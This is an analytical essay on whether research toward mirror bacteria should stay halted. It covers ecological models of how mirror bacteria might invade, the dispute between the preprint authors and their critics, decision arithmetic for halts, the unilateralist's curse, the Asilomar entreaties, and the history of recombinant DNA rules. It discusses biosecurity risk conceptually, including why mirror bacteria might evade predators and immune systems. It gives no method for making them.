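Food without handedness gives mirror bacteria no advantage over ordinary bacteria, which eat it just as well. A quick reader of the 2024 argument could miss that being able to live on such food does not mean mirror bacteria would win a competition for it.

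The picture changes when mirror bacteria die more slowly than their rivals. The models cover several settings:

| Setting | How the bacteria die | Do a few mirror bacteria spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed system that recycles its nutrients | Both kinds at the same rate | No |
| Tank with a steady flow of food in and liquid out (a chemostat) | The flow removes both kinds at the same rate | No |
| Tank or closed system with many resident species | Both at the same rate, or mirror bacteria more slowly | Only if the deaths they avoid outweigh the growth they lose |
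| Closed system with a predator | The predator eats only natural bacteria | Yes, if predation is strong enough |
| Closed system with antibiotics and fighting between microbes | Natural bacteria may die faster | Yes, under a wide range of conditions |
| Closed system of microbes that make their own food | Natural microbes may die faster | Yes, if their lower death rate makes up for slower growth |
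| Infected tissue | Immune cells swallow mirror bacteria | Not from a small start, unless the immune cells lose nearly all their effectiveness |

For the settings with many species, Pla-Mauri and colleagues derive a general condition. Mirror-handed food is so scarce that they can leave it out, and what remains is a simple sum:

*growth rate of a few mirror bacteria = (natural death rate − mirror death rate) − growth lost on natural-handed food*

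The mirror population grows if births exceed deaths and shrinks if deaths exceed births. Suppose, for illustration, that every hundred ordinary bacteria have ten births and ten deaths a day, while every hundred mirror bacteria have only six births because their reversed handedness makes them worse at feeding. If the mirror bacteria also have ten deaths, their population shrinks by four a day. If they have only five deaths, it grows by one a day, despite their poorer feeding.

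The model of microbes that make their own food gives a similar rule. In it, strains compete for a scarce nutrient such as phosphorus, and the strain with the higher ratio of uptake rate to death rate wins. A mirror strain that took up the nutrient 70% as fast as its natural competitor would win if it died less than 70% as fast.

In these models, heavy killing of ordinary bacteria helps mirror bacteria because it leaves more food for them. Pla-Mauri and colleagues therefore conclude that an antibiotic that worked against mirror bacteria in a laboratory test might help them in a living community of microbes, by removing the ordinary competitors that had been keeping them out.

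So the same equations can predict failure or success, depending on the death rates put into them. For the tank with many species, Pla-Mauri and colleagues first get failure by assuming that a mirror bacterium differs from its natural counterpart "only by chirality and not by demographic parameters", which include the death rate. This separation is awkward, because if predators and viruses recognise their prey by its handedness, reversing the handedness would change the death rate. The researchers then consider a lower death rate and get the condition above, but they still describe the shortage of suitable food as the core reason an invasion fails.

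### How the conclusion changed

The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* became more cautious between versions. The first abstract stated that mirror life "faces severe limitations", described the biosphere as a strong barrier to its spread, and ended by calling the widespread establishment of mirror organisms "highly unlikely". The second says that mirror life "might face severe limitations" and omits the other two claims. It ends by stressing that ecological constraints matter in judging the risk.

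The revised paper kept some of its earlier claims. In July 2026 six scientists who had worked on the technical report, among them Binder, Cooper, Kevin Esvelt and David Relman, posted a response, *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the models and noted that the second version had taken some of their earlier comments into account. But they found that a table caption still called invasion "highly unlikely under realistic conditions". The discussion still described competition for food as an effective form of "distributed containment".

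The team removed its main claim from the abstract but kept it elsewhere in the paper, so a reader who compared only the two abstracts would think the team had withdrawn it.

### Whether deaths depend on handedness

The main objection of Agashe and colleagues starts from the undisputed point that a population grows only if births exceed deaths. Both sides also accept that mirror bacteria would probably have fewer births, but they disagree about deaths.

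Some causes of death, such as drying out or being washed out of a tank, would affect mirror and natural bacteria alike. Others, including viruses, many predators, the weapons of rival microbes and much of the immune system, depend on recognising or processing molecules of a particular handedness. Agashe and colleagues call deaths from these causes chirality-dependent mortality. Mirror bacteria would largely escape it, so the more of it there is in a place, the better they would do there compared with natural bacteria.

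The preprint's best-known results come from models without any deaths of this kind. Agashe and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would fail under those conditions, and point out that long-standing ecological theory predicts this. When two species compete for the same food and are otherwise alike, the one that gets less out of it loses. The theory also predicts that if a predator keeps down the stronger competitor, a weaker one that the predator cannot eat may be able to invade. The preprint's model with a predator reproduces this result, and Agashe and colleagues read it as showing that invasion is possible and "even likely".

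They also complain about where the results appear. The second version's supplement contains two further models in which mirror microbes can invade, one with fighting between microbes and one with microbes that make their own food. The main text mentions these in a single sentence, only as two other case studies in the supplement. The supplement also contains the general condition, that mirror bacteria must gain more from fewer deaths than they lose from slower growth. Pla-Mauri and colleagues wrote that condition themselves, so very little of the mathematics is still in dispute.

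The preprint also offers two arguments that do not depend on the models. One is that nobody has found a "shadow biosphere", meaning a second kind of life with a different chemistry living alongside our own, which might suggest that such life cannot survive here. Agashe and colleagues reply that a simpler explanation is that ordinary life has no evolutionary route to mirror life in any relevant length of time. Their reply is the stronger argument, because if mirror life could never have arisen, its absence is very little evidence about whether it would survive.

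The other argument is that a variety of species protects an ecosystem against invaders. Agashe and colleagues agree that variety can make invasion harder, but they note that foreign species still often invade the tropics, which are full of species. The protection is therefore incomplete, but these invasions don't show how well it would work against mirror bacteria, which would be worse at using most of the local food and freer from enemies than any earlier invader.

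### How common such deaths are

The dispute is therefore about how much of the killing of bacteria in real environments depends on handedness. Pla-Mauri and colleagues argue that the amount required in their predator model is unusual. They write, in a passage that Agashe and colleagues quote, that this condition applies mainly where an ecosystem "is already degraded" or a predator has exceptionally strong control over its prey.

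The supplement gives some evidence for this. Pla-Mauri and colleagues took laboratory measurements of protists feeding on microscopic algae and other plankton, and compared how effectively the protists attacked with how fast their prey could grow. Nearly all the typical values were well below the level at which mirror bacteria take over in the model. The researchers add that predators find prey easily in a small laboratory vessel, so they should do worse in the wild.

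This is the most direct attempt by either side to tie the models to data, but it does not settle much. The prey were plankton, so the measurements provide little evidence about bacteria in soil or inside an animal. They also cover only predation, while viruses, rival microbes and immune systems also kill bacteria, and mirror bacteria might escape those too. Finally, the measurements give the rate at which one predator removes prey, but working out what share of all deaths predators cause also requires knowing how many predators there are.

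Agashe and colleagues, by contrast, write that viruses, protists, rival microbes and immune systems often cause most bacterial deaths in surface waters, living soils, slimy microbial films and host tissues. They say strong control by predators in such places "is not an aberration". For the surface ocean, they cite a study of viruses and photosynthetic bacteria in the North Pacific. For the rest, they mostly refer readers to a chapter of the technical report they helped to write, where they found invasion plausible in many settings, including most ecosystems that are rich in species or matter to people.

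Their general claim is more plausible than the preprint's because it counts all the causes of death that depend on handedness, while the preprint's calculation counts only one. Its weakness is that we can know protists cause many of the deaths in a pond without knowing how many of those deaths a mirror bacterium would escape. If protists swallowed and killed mirror bacteria without being able to digest them, some predation would not depend on handedness. Agashe and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to be "largely or wholly resistant" to predators. The difference between "largely" and "wholly" matters in a model where a small change in the death rate can turn failure into success.

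A similar uncertainty affects the preprint's model of infection. Pla-Mauri and colleagues used measurements of how fast mouse macrophages, which are scavenging immune cells, swallow ordinary bacteria. At that rate, macrophages already in the tissue would easily clear a small number of invaders, and they would have to lose nearly all their effectiveness before mirror bacteria could establish themselves. The researchers allowed for swallowed mirror cells being toxic by assuming that each macrophage could hold fewer of them. But they based the swallowing rate on natural bacteria, and how far it would fall for mirror bacteria is disputed.

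The rate would probably not fall to zero, since macrophages swallow even latex beads. But Cooper and Sweere expect macrophages to be much worse at finding, engulfing and digesting mirror bacteria. These losses multiply, so if each step worked a fifth as well as usual, the combined effect would be less than one per cent of normal. The model is therefore useful mainly for showing how large the loss would have to be. It also gives some support to the view that partial immune defences could be enough against a small infection.

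It is unclear whether Pla-Mauri and colleagues have answered the July comment. Their supplement's argument about typical predation is relevant, but the supplement is undated and doesn't mention the comment. No journal version of the preprint seems to have appeared.

More modelling of a similar kind is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, since both sides already agree on what the equations imply. Measurements might, and some would not require a mirror organism. Cooper and Sweere suggest studying how natural bacteria fare when surrounded by mirror nutrients, which would approximate the feeding problem that mirror bacteria would face. They also want researchers to find out how far predators, rival microbes and immune systems each depend on handedness. The results would improve estimates of both the growth that mirror bacteria would lose and the deaths that they would avoid. Because the results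 would come from molecules and natural cells, they could narrow the estimate for a whole mirror bacterium but not settle it.

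## How much should a lower risk estimate loosen a halt?

Suppose the measurements showed that predators or immune cells cope better with mirror molecules than the signatories feared. That would lower the estimated danger, but people who accepted every result could still disagree about whether to loosen the halt, because the decision also depends on how bad a disaster would be and what would be lost by keeping the halt.

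A standard way to combine these is to compare expected values. A halt is worth keeping as long as

*probability of disaster × cost of disaster > benefit forgone*

The relevant probability is the extra chance of disaster from lifting the halt. The break-even probability, at which lifting the halt and keeping it are equally good, is the benefit of the research divided by the harm a disaster would do. If a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as the research would do good, the break-even probability is 0.1%.

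The halt gives up only what biologists would learn from building a mirror cell and perhaps an easier way of making some drugs. Chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Adamala and colleagues also considered using mirror cells as living treatments, but thought other approaches could do the same job.

### What one reassuring study changes

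The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. A study then reports "no danger". Such studies report "no danger" 90% of the time when there is none. They also do so 60% of the time when the danger is real, because they are too crude to detect it reliably.

In a hundred such cases, the danger would be real in 50, and the study would reassure people in 30 of those. There would be no danger in the other 50, and the study would reassure people in 45 of them. The danger would therefore be real in 30 of the 75 cases where the study was reassuring, or 40%.

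The reader should therefore lower their estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 40%. The study may have been done honestly and well, and readers are right to worry a little less. But if the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, 40% is still 400 times the break-even probability, so the halt should stay as it was.

The same study could settle a dispute in which the harm from a disaster would be only twice as large as the benefit. The break-even probability would then be 50%, so a fall in the risk estimate to 40% would be enough to justify going ahead.

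The table shows how many reassuring studies in a row would lower a risk estimate from 50% to below the break-even point. A weak study is the kind just described. A strong study also reports "no danger" 90% of the time when there is none, but does so only 1% of the time when there is danger.

| Loss compared with benefit | Break-even probability | Weak studies needed | Strong studies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
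| 2 times | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 100 times | 1% | 12 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 18 | 2 |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 35 | 4 |

A study that finds a low risk is persuasive to the extent that it would have been unlikely to do so if the danger were real. The 2026 ecological models that gave every bacterium the same death rate are weak evidence by this standard, because they would have predicted that mirror bacteria fail whether or not real predators spare them. The table also assumes that each study's errors are independent of the others', but ten studies that share a doubtful assumption provide little more evidence than one.

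The example also assumes that disaster would certainly follow if the danger were real, but a mirror bacterium would first have to escape the laboratory. If the chance of escape were one in a hundred, belief in the danger would have to fall only to 10% to reach break-even, and six weak studies would be enough. The signatories would probably reject such a low chance of escape, since they distrust containment and expect that other people could copy the method.

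The rule also leads to different decisions for different kinds of research. Some components of a mirror cell are useful on their own, so restricting them means losing more benefits, and making one adds less danger than making the whole organism. A lower risk estimate could therefore justify loosening restrictions on components long before it justified making a mirror bacterium.

### The value of waiting

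So far the choice has been between going ahead now and never going ahead. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher examined decisions where waiting is also possible and one option cannot be undone. Their example was the development of natural land, which can be postponed but not reversed.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that might contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Keeping the forest brings benefits of 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later brings 140 in either case. Someone who has to make a permanent decision today must guess, but someone who can wait and find out can choose the better option in each case, getting 320 or 140. Economists call the value of the information gained by delay the quasi-option value.

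Fisher returned to the subject with Michael Hanemann in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), which showed that people who ignore the chance of learning more always understate the advantage of leaving the land alone. Acting at once may still be right if its benefit outweighs the value of what people would learn by waiting.

Waiting can be right even after the estimated risk has fallen below break-even, if better evidence is on the way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the benefit is 1, the loss is 1,000, and the estimated probability of the danger has dropped to 0.05%, half the break-even probability. Going ahead now has an expected value of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Now suppose that a decisive test will be ready next year, and that waiting for it would reduce the benefit by 5%. Waiting, then going ahead only if the test finds no danger, has an expected value of about 0.95, nearly twice as much.

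The argument works only if people can learn about the risk during the halt. As the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If nobody studies the risk during a halt, the halt has to be justified by the simple comparison of risk and benefit.

It also matters whether people can get the information without going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann contrast research on the medicinal properties of wild plants, which people can do without clearing the land, with drilling for oil, where only exploratory wells will show whether there is enough to sell. When going ahead is the only way to learn, the case for doing so on a small scale is stronger. Someone could argue that mirror bacteria are like the oil, because only a living one would show how they behave.

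I don't think the comparison holds. Researchers can study much of what is in dispute using molecules and natural cells. An exploratory well is also a small step with limited consequences, but creating the first mirror bacterium would show other people how to make more, including people who wanted no safeguards.

A halt can itself do irreversible harm, for instance if patients die while waiting for a treatment. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. This harm looks small for a halt on mirror bacteria, but it would be much larger for a halt on research that was the only route to a vaccine.

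### Why the most optimistic judge matters most

The calculations above assume a single decision-maker. But many laboratories, companies and governments might one day be able to make a mirror bacterium, and it would take only one of them to do it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many actors can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the risk tends to take it.

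If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Each actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* actors hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten actors and a 5% chance each, that is about 40%.

This can happen even when every actor cares only about the common good, as in the philosophers' model, where estimates of a project's value are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest one determines whether somebody acts, and it tends to be higher when more people make estimates. In one of their examples, a single actor would go ahead with a harmful project about 16% of the time. With four such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

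Their clearest historical case involves an invasive species. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

One reassuring paper can therefore weaken a halt even when most experts are unmoved. Suppose that nine of the ten actors find the paper unconvincing and each still has a 5% chance of going ahead, while the tenth believes it and that actor's chance rises to 50%. The chance that somebody acts goes from 40% to 68%. A survey of the ten would still show nine firmly supporting the halt. Overconfident papers therefore deserve a quick, public answer even if few specialists would believe them. The reply by Agashe and colleagues to the ecological preprint is useful for this reason as well as for its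 science.

The 40% figure holds only if the actors decide independently, but scientists read the same journals and talk to each other. If all ten always decided alike, the chance that anyone went ahead would be 5%. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, and nobody seems to be trying. For now, the curse applies mostly to smaller steps, such as making a sensitive component, which one laboratory or funder can take without the others' agreement. It will matter more for the organism itself as the cost falls.

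Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence before deciding. They can ask what they would believe if their estimate turned out to be the most optimistic, and act only if the expected benefit is well above zero. Or they can leave the decision to the group, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss it. National laws solve only part of the problem, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to permit the work.

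Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of the past may have been so deferential that a push towards independence helped.

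Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, considers actors who learn from what others do. If nine capable laboratories have held back, the tenth can take that as evidence that going ahead is a bad idea. The writer explains in the comments that such learning is close to one of the remedies in the original paper, so the post isn't a rebuttal.

I think the record of mavericks is a good guide when mistakes are recoverable. A scientist with a wrong theory loses an argument, and others carry on. But the record is a poor guide to a step that could do permanent damage everywhere, because many successes would not make up for one failure of that size.

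Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block a decision. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will turn down some things it should accept. Anyone who writes a condition for ending a halt has to say how many people the evidence must convince.

### What would count as showing that mirror life is safe?

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. The meeting led to 27 documents called entreaties. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says participants spent three months drafting and revising them, and each needed the support of at least 10% of attendees. In an article for Think Global Health, two of the 38 signatories of the 2024 warning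 write that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing the entreaty on mirror life. This entreaty asks people not to create such life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

The test in the *Science* article had been whether mirror life posed "extraordinary dangers", while Adamala and Glass wrote of "unacceptable risks". Severe risks are more common than extraordinary ones, so the entreaty, read literally, requires more evidence of safety than the article does. "Unacceptable" comes closest to the decision rule, because how much risk people should accept depends on what they get in return.

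All three versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to make a mirror organism. But few people now want to make mirror bacteria, so nobody has much reason to pay for a demonstration that the bacteria are safe. The people who want to test the danger are mostly those already worried about it.

Taken strictly, the condition requires showing that no mirror organism would do severe harm to any host or habitat, and nobody could test every case. Experiments on one weak strain would not help much, because the condition covers mirror life in general and somebody could make a hardier organism later.

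A more practical reading is that the evidence has to bring the risk below the break-even probability. That might be possible, because the case for danger depends on several claims and fails if any necessary one is false. If researchers found that predators and immune systems kill bacteria mostly in ways that don't depend on handedness, mirror bacteria would lose their main advantage both in the wild and inside a host. But this evidence would be indirect, since it would come from molecules and natural cells. Research could meet the condition for people who accept such evidence, but insisting on seeing a whole mirror bacterium behave harmlessly amounts to a permanent ban, because nobody may make one.

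People also differ widely in what convinces them. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers polled 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff on how risky it would be to create mirror life. Of these, 36% did not know, 34% thought it very or extremely risky and 30% moderately or slightly risky. Nobody chose "not risky at all". On whether to prohibit research aimed explicitly at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 42% were unsure.

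The entreaty does not name anyone to decide when the evidence has become convincing. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) traces part of this problem to the document being an entreaty. In 1975 the scientists made a commitment about their own conduct, which the US National Institutes of Health turned into official guidelines the following year. An entreaty is a request to others, so its signatories have made no commitment that a regulator could build on.

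A European Environment Agency chapter on the precautionary principle criticises earlier definitions for using triple negatives and for not specifying how strong the evidence must be in each case. The entreaty's sentence has both faults (its three negatives are "not", "unless" and "not"). According to the University of Kent, the workshop's organisers want "evidence gates", scientific milestones fixed in advance that trigger a new assessment in stages. These would help because deciding beforehand which results count makes it harder for either side to change its standard after seeing them.

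### Testing the danger without bringing it closer

If lifting a halt depends on new evidence, someone has to collect that evidence safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy research organisation, has tried to separate experiments that test the danger from those that would help someone create mirror bacteria. It has listed open questions and gives grants for work on them. The proposed experiments do not require developing technology that would itself be a step towards mirror life.

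Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre, told Ireland that he hopes the results will show that "the risk is, or isn't, as high as we thought". He considers the immune system the most important thing to check next, and thinks a laboratory with funding could do it without much difficulty. Fady also wants an immediate moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. The two positions are compatible because the value of waiting comes from using the time to learn.

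Adamala and colleagues set a similar limit. They favour research on the risks only if nobody makes a mirror bacterium or any of its key precursors along the way. This test is sensible because it depends on what an experiment would produce. A researcher's stated purpose is a much weaker safeguard, since a study meant to measure the risk could still leave behind a component or method that somebody else could use.

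The restriction limits what researchers can learn. Experiments on small molecules are the safest, but they are often weak tests in the sense of the worked example, because a purified fragment is not a growing infection. A more realistic test might need larger parts of a mirror cell, and making those would bring researchers closer to making the whole organism. Cooper and Sweere avoid some of this difficulty by reversing the experiment and putting natural bacteria among mirror nutrients. For some questions, though, researchers may have to choose between a stronger test and a safer one. Given the stakes, they should usually choose the safer one and accept a less certain answer.

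### When the estimate goes up

New evidence could also strengthen the case for a halt, for example by suggesting that immune systems would cope less well than people thought or that the capability could arrive sooner. AI is one reason to expect faster progress in biology generally. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, calls for people to track advances in AI and biology together and for governments, industry and researchers to develop safeguards.

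It is unclear how many years AI might take off the forecasts for mirror bacteria. AI can help a great deal with the remaining design and calculation, but it may speed up the laboratory work less. A forecast of 10 to 30 years made in 2024 or 2025 still needs regular revision, and it would be unwise to treat 10 years as a guaranteed minimum.

Faster progress raises the chance that somebody makes a mirror bacterium, partly by increasing the number of people who can, though it doesn't make the organism more harmful. If AI adds another ten actors to the ten in the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so rises from 40% to 64%. If a reassuring study meanwhile lowers the estimated chance that the organism is dangerous from 50% to 40%, the combined chance that somebody makes a mirror bacterium and that it is dangerous still rises, from 20% to about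 26%. So the case for the halt could grow stronger even as scientists become less worried about the organism.

AI also makes it harder to rely on safeguards that one user can remove. Rice University describes a discussion of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, at the 2025 meeting. Its developers left the sequences of viruses known to infect people out of the training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online.

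Shorter timelines also leave less time to learn. Researchers can run several rounds of tests before anyone faces the decision if a capability is 20 years away, but they may get only one round if it is five years away. In that case, people will need to agree beforehand on what the results would mean. On the other hand, AI might make it easier for chemists to produce mirror drugs, so keeping the halt would mean giving up fewer benefits.

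### Could this reasoning justify halting anything?

Multiplying probability by harm has a well-known weakness because a large enough harm can justify a halt at almost any probability. Someone could imagine a way for nearly any new technology to end human life, give it a one-in-a-billion chance and demand a halt. Counting everyone who might live in the future lowers the break-even probability so far that no research could be safe enough to meet it.

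One reply is that stopping a technology can also lead to deaths, and a widely useful one might prevent a catastrophe, so a tiny chance of disaster from going ahead has to be weighed against a tiny chance of disaster from holding back. The European Environment Agency's chapter likewise objects to taking too narrow a view of the pros and cons of action and inaction. This reply defends most research against the argument, but it does little for mirror bacteria, because nobody has suggested a catastrophe that only they could prevent.

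In the table, raising the loss from a thousand to a million times the benefit only roughly doubles the number of studies needed, from 18 weak ones to 35, or from two strong ones to four. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that enough evidence could in principle be gathered even when the stakes are very large. But the studies would share some assumptions, and repeating them would not remove the chance that the whole approach was wrong, which could easily be larger than one in a million.

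This is also why a tiny probability that someone has simply made up deserves little trust. People cannot tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion danger by thinking about it, so a rule that depends on the difference gives no useful guidance. The rule works best when the estimate is far from the break-even point and rests on a mechanism that experts have tried to refute. Mirror bacteria meet these conditions better than most imagined disasters. Even a 5% chance that the signatories' argument is right would be well above break-even in the example.

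An article in Issues in Science and Technology tries to limit the argument in another way. It argues that policy can contain the harm if somebody breaks the rules on other dangerous technologies, while a single rule-breaker with mirror life could end the world. This is a reason to make an exception of mirror life without halting everything else. The contrast is too sharp, since society might not be able to contain the worst engineered pandemic either. Still, whether people could recover from one violation is a better test than whether somebody can imagine a catastrophe.

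*Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* presents Alexander Titus's objection that recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells each led people to imagine worst cases and call for halts, and each time the benefits came without the disasters. This record is a good reason to start with a lower estimate. But if 99 out of 100 such alarms were false, the chance that the next one was real would still be 1%, ten times the break-even probability in the example. The record is also hard to interpret where scientists took precautions, as they did with recombinant DNA before relaxing the rules, because the precautions may have prevented a disaster or there may never have been any danger.

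## What happened to the limits on recombinant DNA when risk estimates fell?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually to put a gene from one species into the cells of another. In 1974 biologists paused some of this work because they feared it might produce dangerous microbes. They resumed most of it in 1975 under strict rules, later decided they had overestimated the danger, and by 1982 had loosened most of the rules. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) says genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, so it is possible to check what people knew each time they changed the limits.

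### A pause on work that people could already do

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine genes from a monkey virus with genes from a bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and part of the plan was to put its genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the *E. coli* experiments. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules on recombinant DNA, tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

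By 1974 other people were planning the same kind of experiment. Some had already asked for the materials, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg recalled being "really shocked".

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two classes of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to put animal DNA into bacteria. They also called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

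Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although many scientists protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this probably means that no breach came to light. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped the experiments of the first class that he had under way, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, wished that the Americans had put their case "less pompously". The pause was not very demanding, since it covered two classes of experiment and the meeting that would reconsider it was only seven months away.

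### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar in February 1975, most of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen. One panel proposed a long list of restrictions. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little.

James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Her question was fair, because the programme of safety experiments the letter had asked for had not begun.

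On the third evening a group of lawyers told the scientists they might be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, opposed the final statement.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) based the new system on matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels. The lowest required only the ordinary good practice of a hospital laboratory, while the highest required airlocks and a shower on the way out. For the riskier experiments they added biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive long outside a laboratory. They continued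 to defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" called its risk levels interim and said people would need to revise them "upward or downward" with experience. It also listed unknowns, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. But it did not say which results would justify a change, so later committees had to work that out while researchers pressed for looser rules.

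The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. European biologists also influenced the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor on both sides of the ocean. In mid-1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which banned some experiments and assigned every other kind a level of physical and biological containment. For one of the stricter biological levels, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

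The guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress tried to extend them to private companies and introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Berg hated the political fight. He told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

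### Why the estimates fell

In June 1977 the NIH brought experts together in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, into a pathogen. They agreed that it could not. By October Berg had changed his assessment too.

Much of the reasoning at Falmouth had already come up at Asilomar. Fredrickson points out that one of the Asilomar panels had made similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to take them in. Anderson and another British scientist had also presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. So the risk estimate fell partly because people had time to study evidence and calculations that some of them already knew about.

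The Falmouth conclusion covered only one strain of bacteria. The NIH therefore held further meetings on viruses and on germs that attack plants.

Ordinary research also provided some reassurance. People at Asilomar had worried that bacteria carrying random pieces of animal DNA might make harmful animal proteins. Work with recombinant DNA then showed that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches that the animal's cells have to cut out before they can make the protein. Bacteria generally cannot do this, so they were less likely to make such proteins by accident. Fredrickson notes that only the experiments people regarded as potentially hazardous could answer some of the safety questions. This resembles Fisher and Hanemann's example of an oil field, where only drilling shows what is there.

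### What the safety tests found

The best-known test asked whether bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus could infect animals or give them tumours. The NIH planned to run it at Fort Detrick, a former centre of American biological weapons research. The plan was controversial enough to end up in court, where the opinion in *Mack v. Califano* (1978) noted that many scientists already considered the fears exaggerated.

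The experiment went ahead, and mice that received the living bacteria did not catch the virus. But Susan Wright, whose account appears in Grist, says that some test animals developed tumours and that this "had the NIH campus buzzing". She also accuses the planners of choosing weakened bacteria because they were unlikely to do harm. A transcript of one planning meeting includes the remark "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". It also records someone saying that using known disease-causing germs would make more scientific sense but would be a step in the wrong direction politically.

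This is a serious criticism, because a test with weakened bacteria might look reassuring even if hardier ones were dangerous. But most researchers used weakened bacteria, so the test gave useful evidence about everyday practice and much less about what could happen with a different microbe.

Researchers also tested how long the weakened bacteria would survive outside their normal laboratory conditions. In December 1979 a member of the NIH committee complained that they had lasted longer than expected in people, in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. He added that nobody had checked whether they passed genes to the most common bacteria in the human gut. Longer survival meant that biological containment was weaker than its designers had promised, although it did not make the bacteria harmful.

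### How the rules came down

| Date | Change in the rules | Main evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists defer two classes of experiment | Expert judgement, with few data |
| February 1975 | Most work resumes under four levels of containment | Expert judgement and some studies of K-12 |
| Mid-1976 | The NIH issues detailed guidelines and bans some experiments | Largely the same |
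| December 1978 | The NIH lowers most containment levels and exempts the least risky experiments | Falmouth, further expert meetings and experience |
| 1979 to August 1982 | The NIH exempts many more experiments and requires fewer approvals | The tumour-virus and survival tests, and wider use without known harm |

The first big relaxation of the rules, in December 1978, came before the NIH announced the results of the tumour-virus test and before it first proposed a formal plan for assessing the risks, in April 1979. The tests could therefore support the decision, but they could not have caused it.

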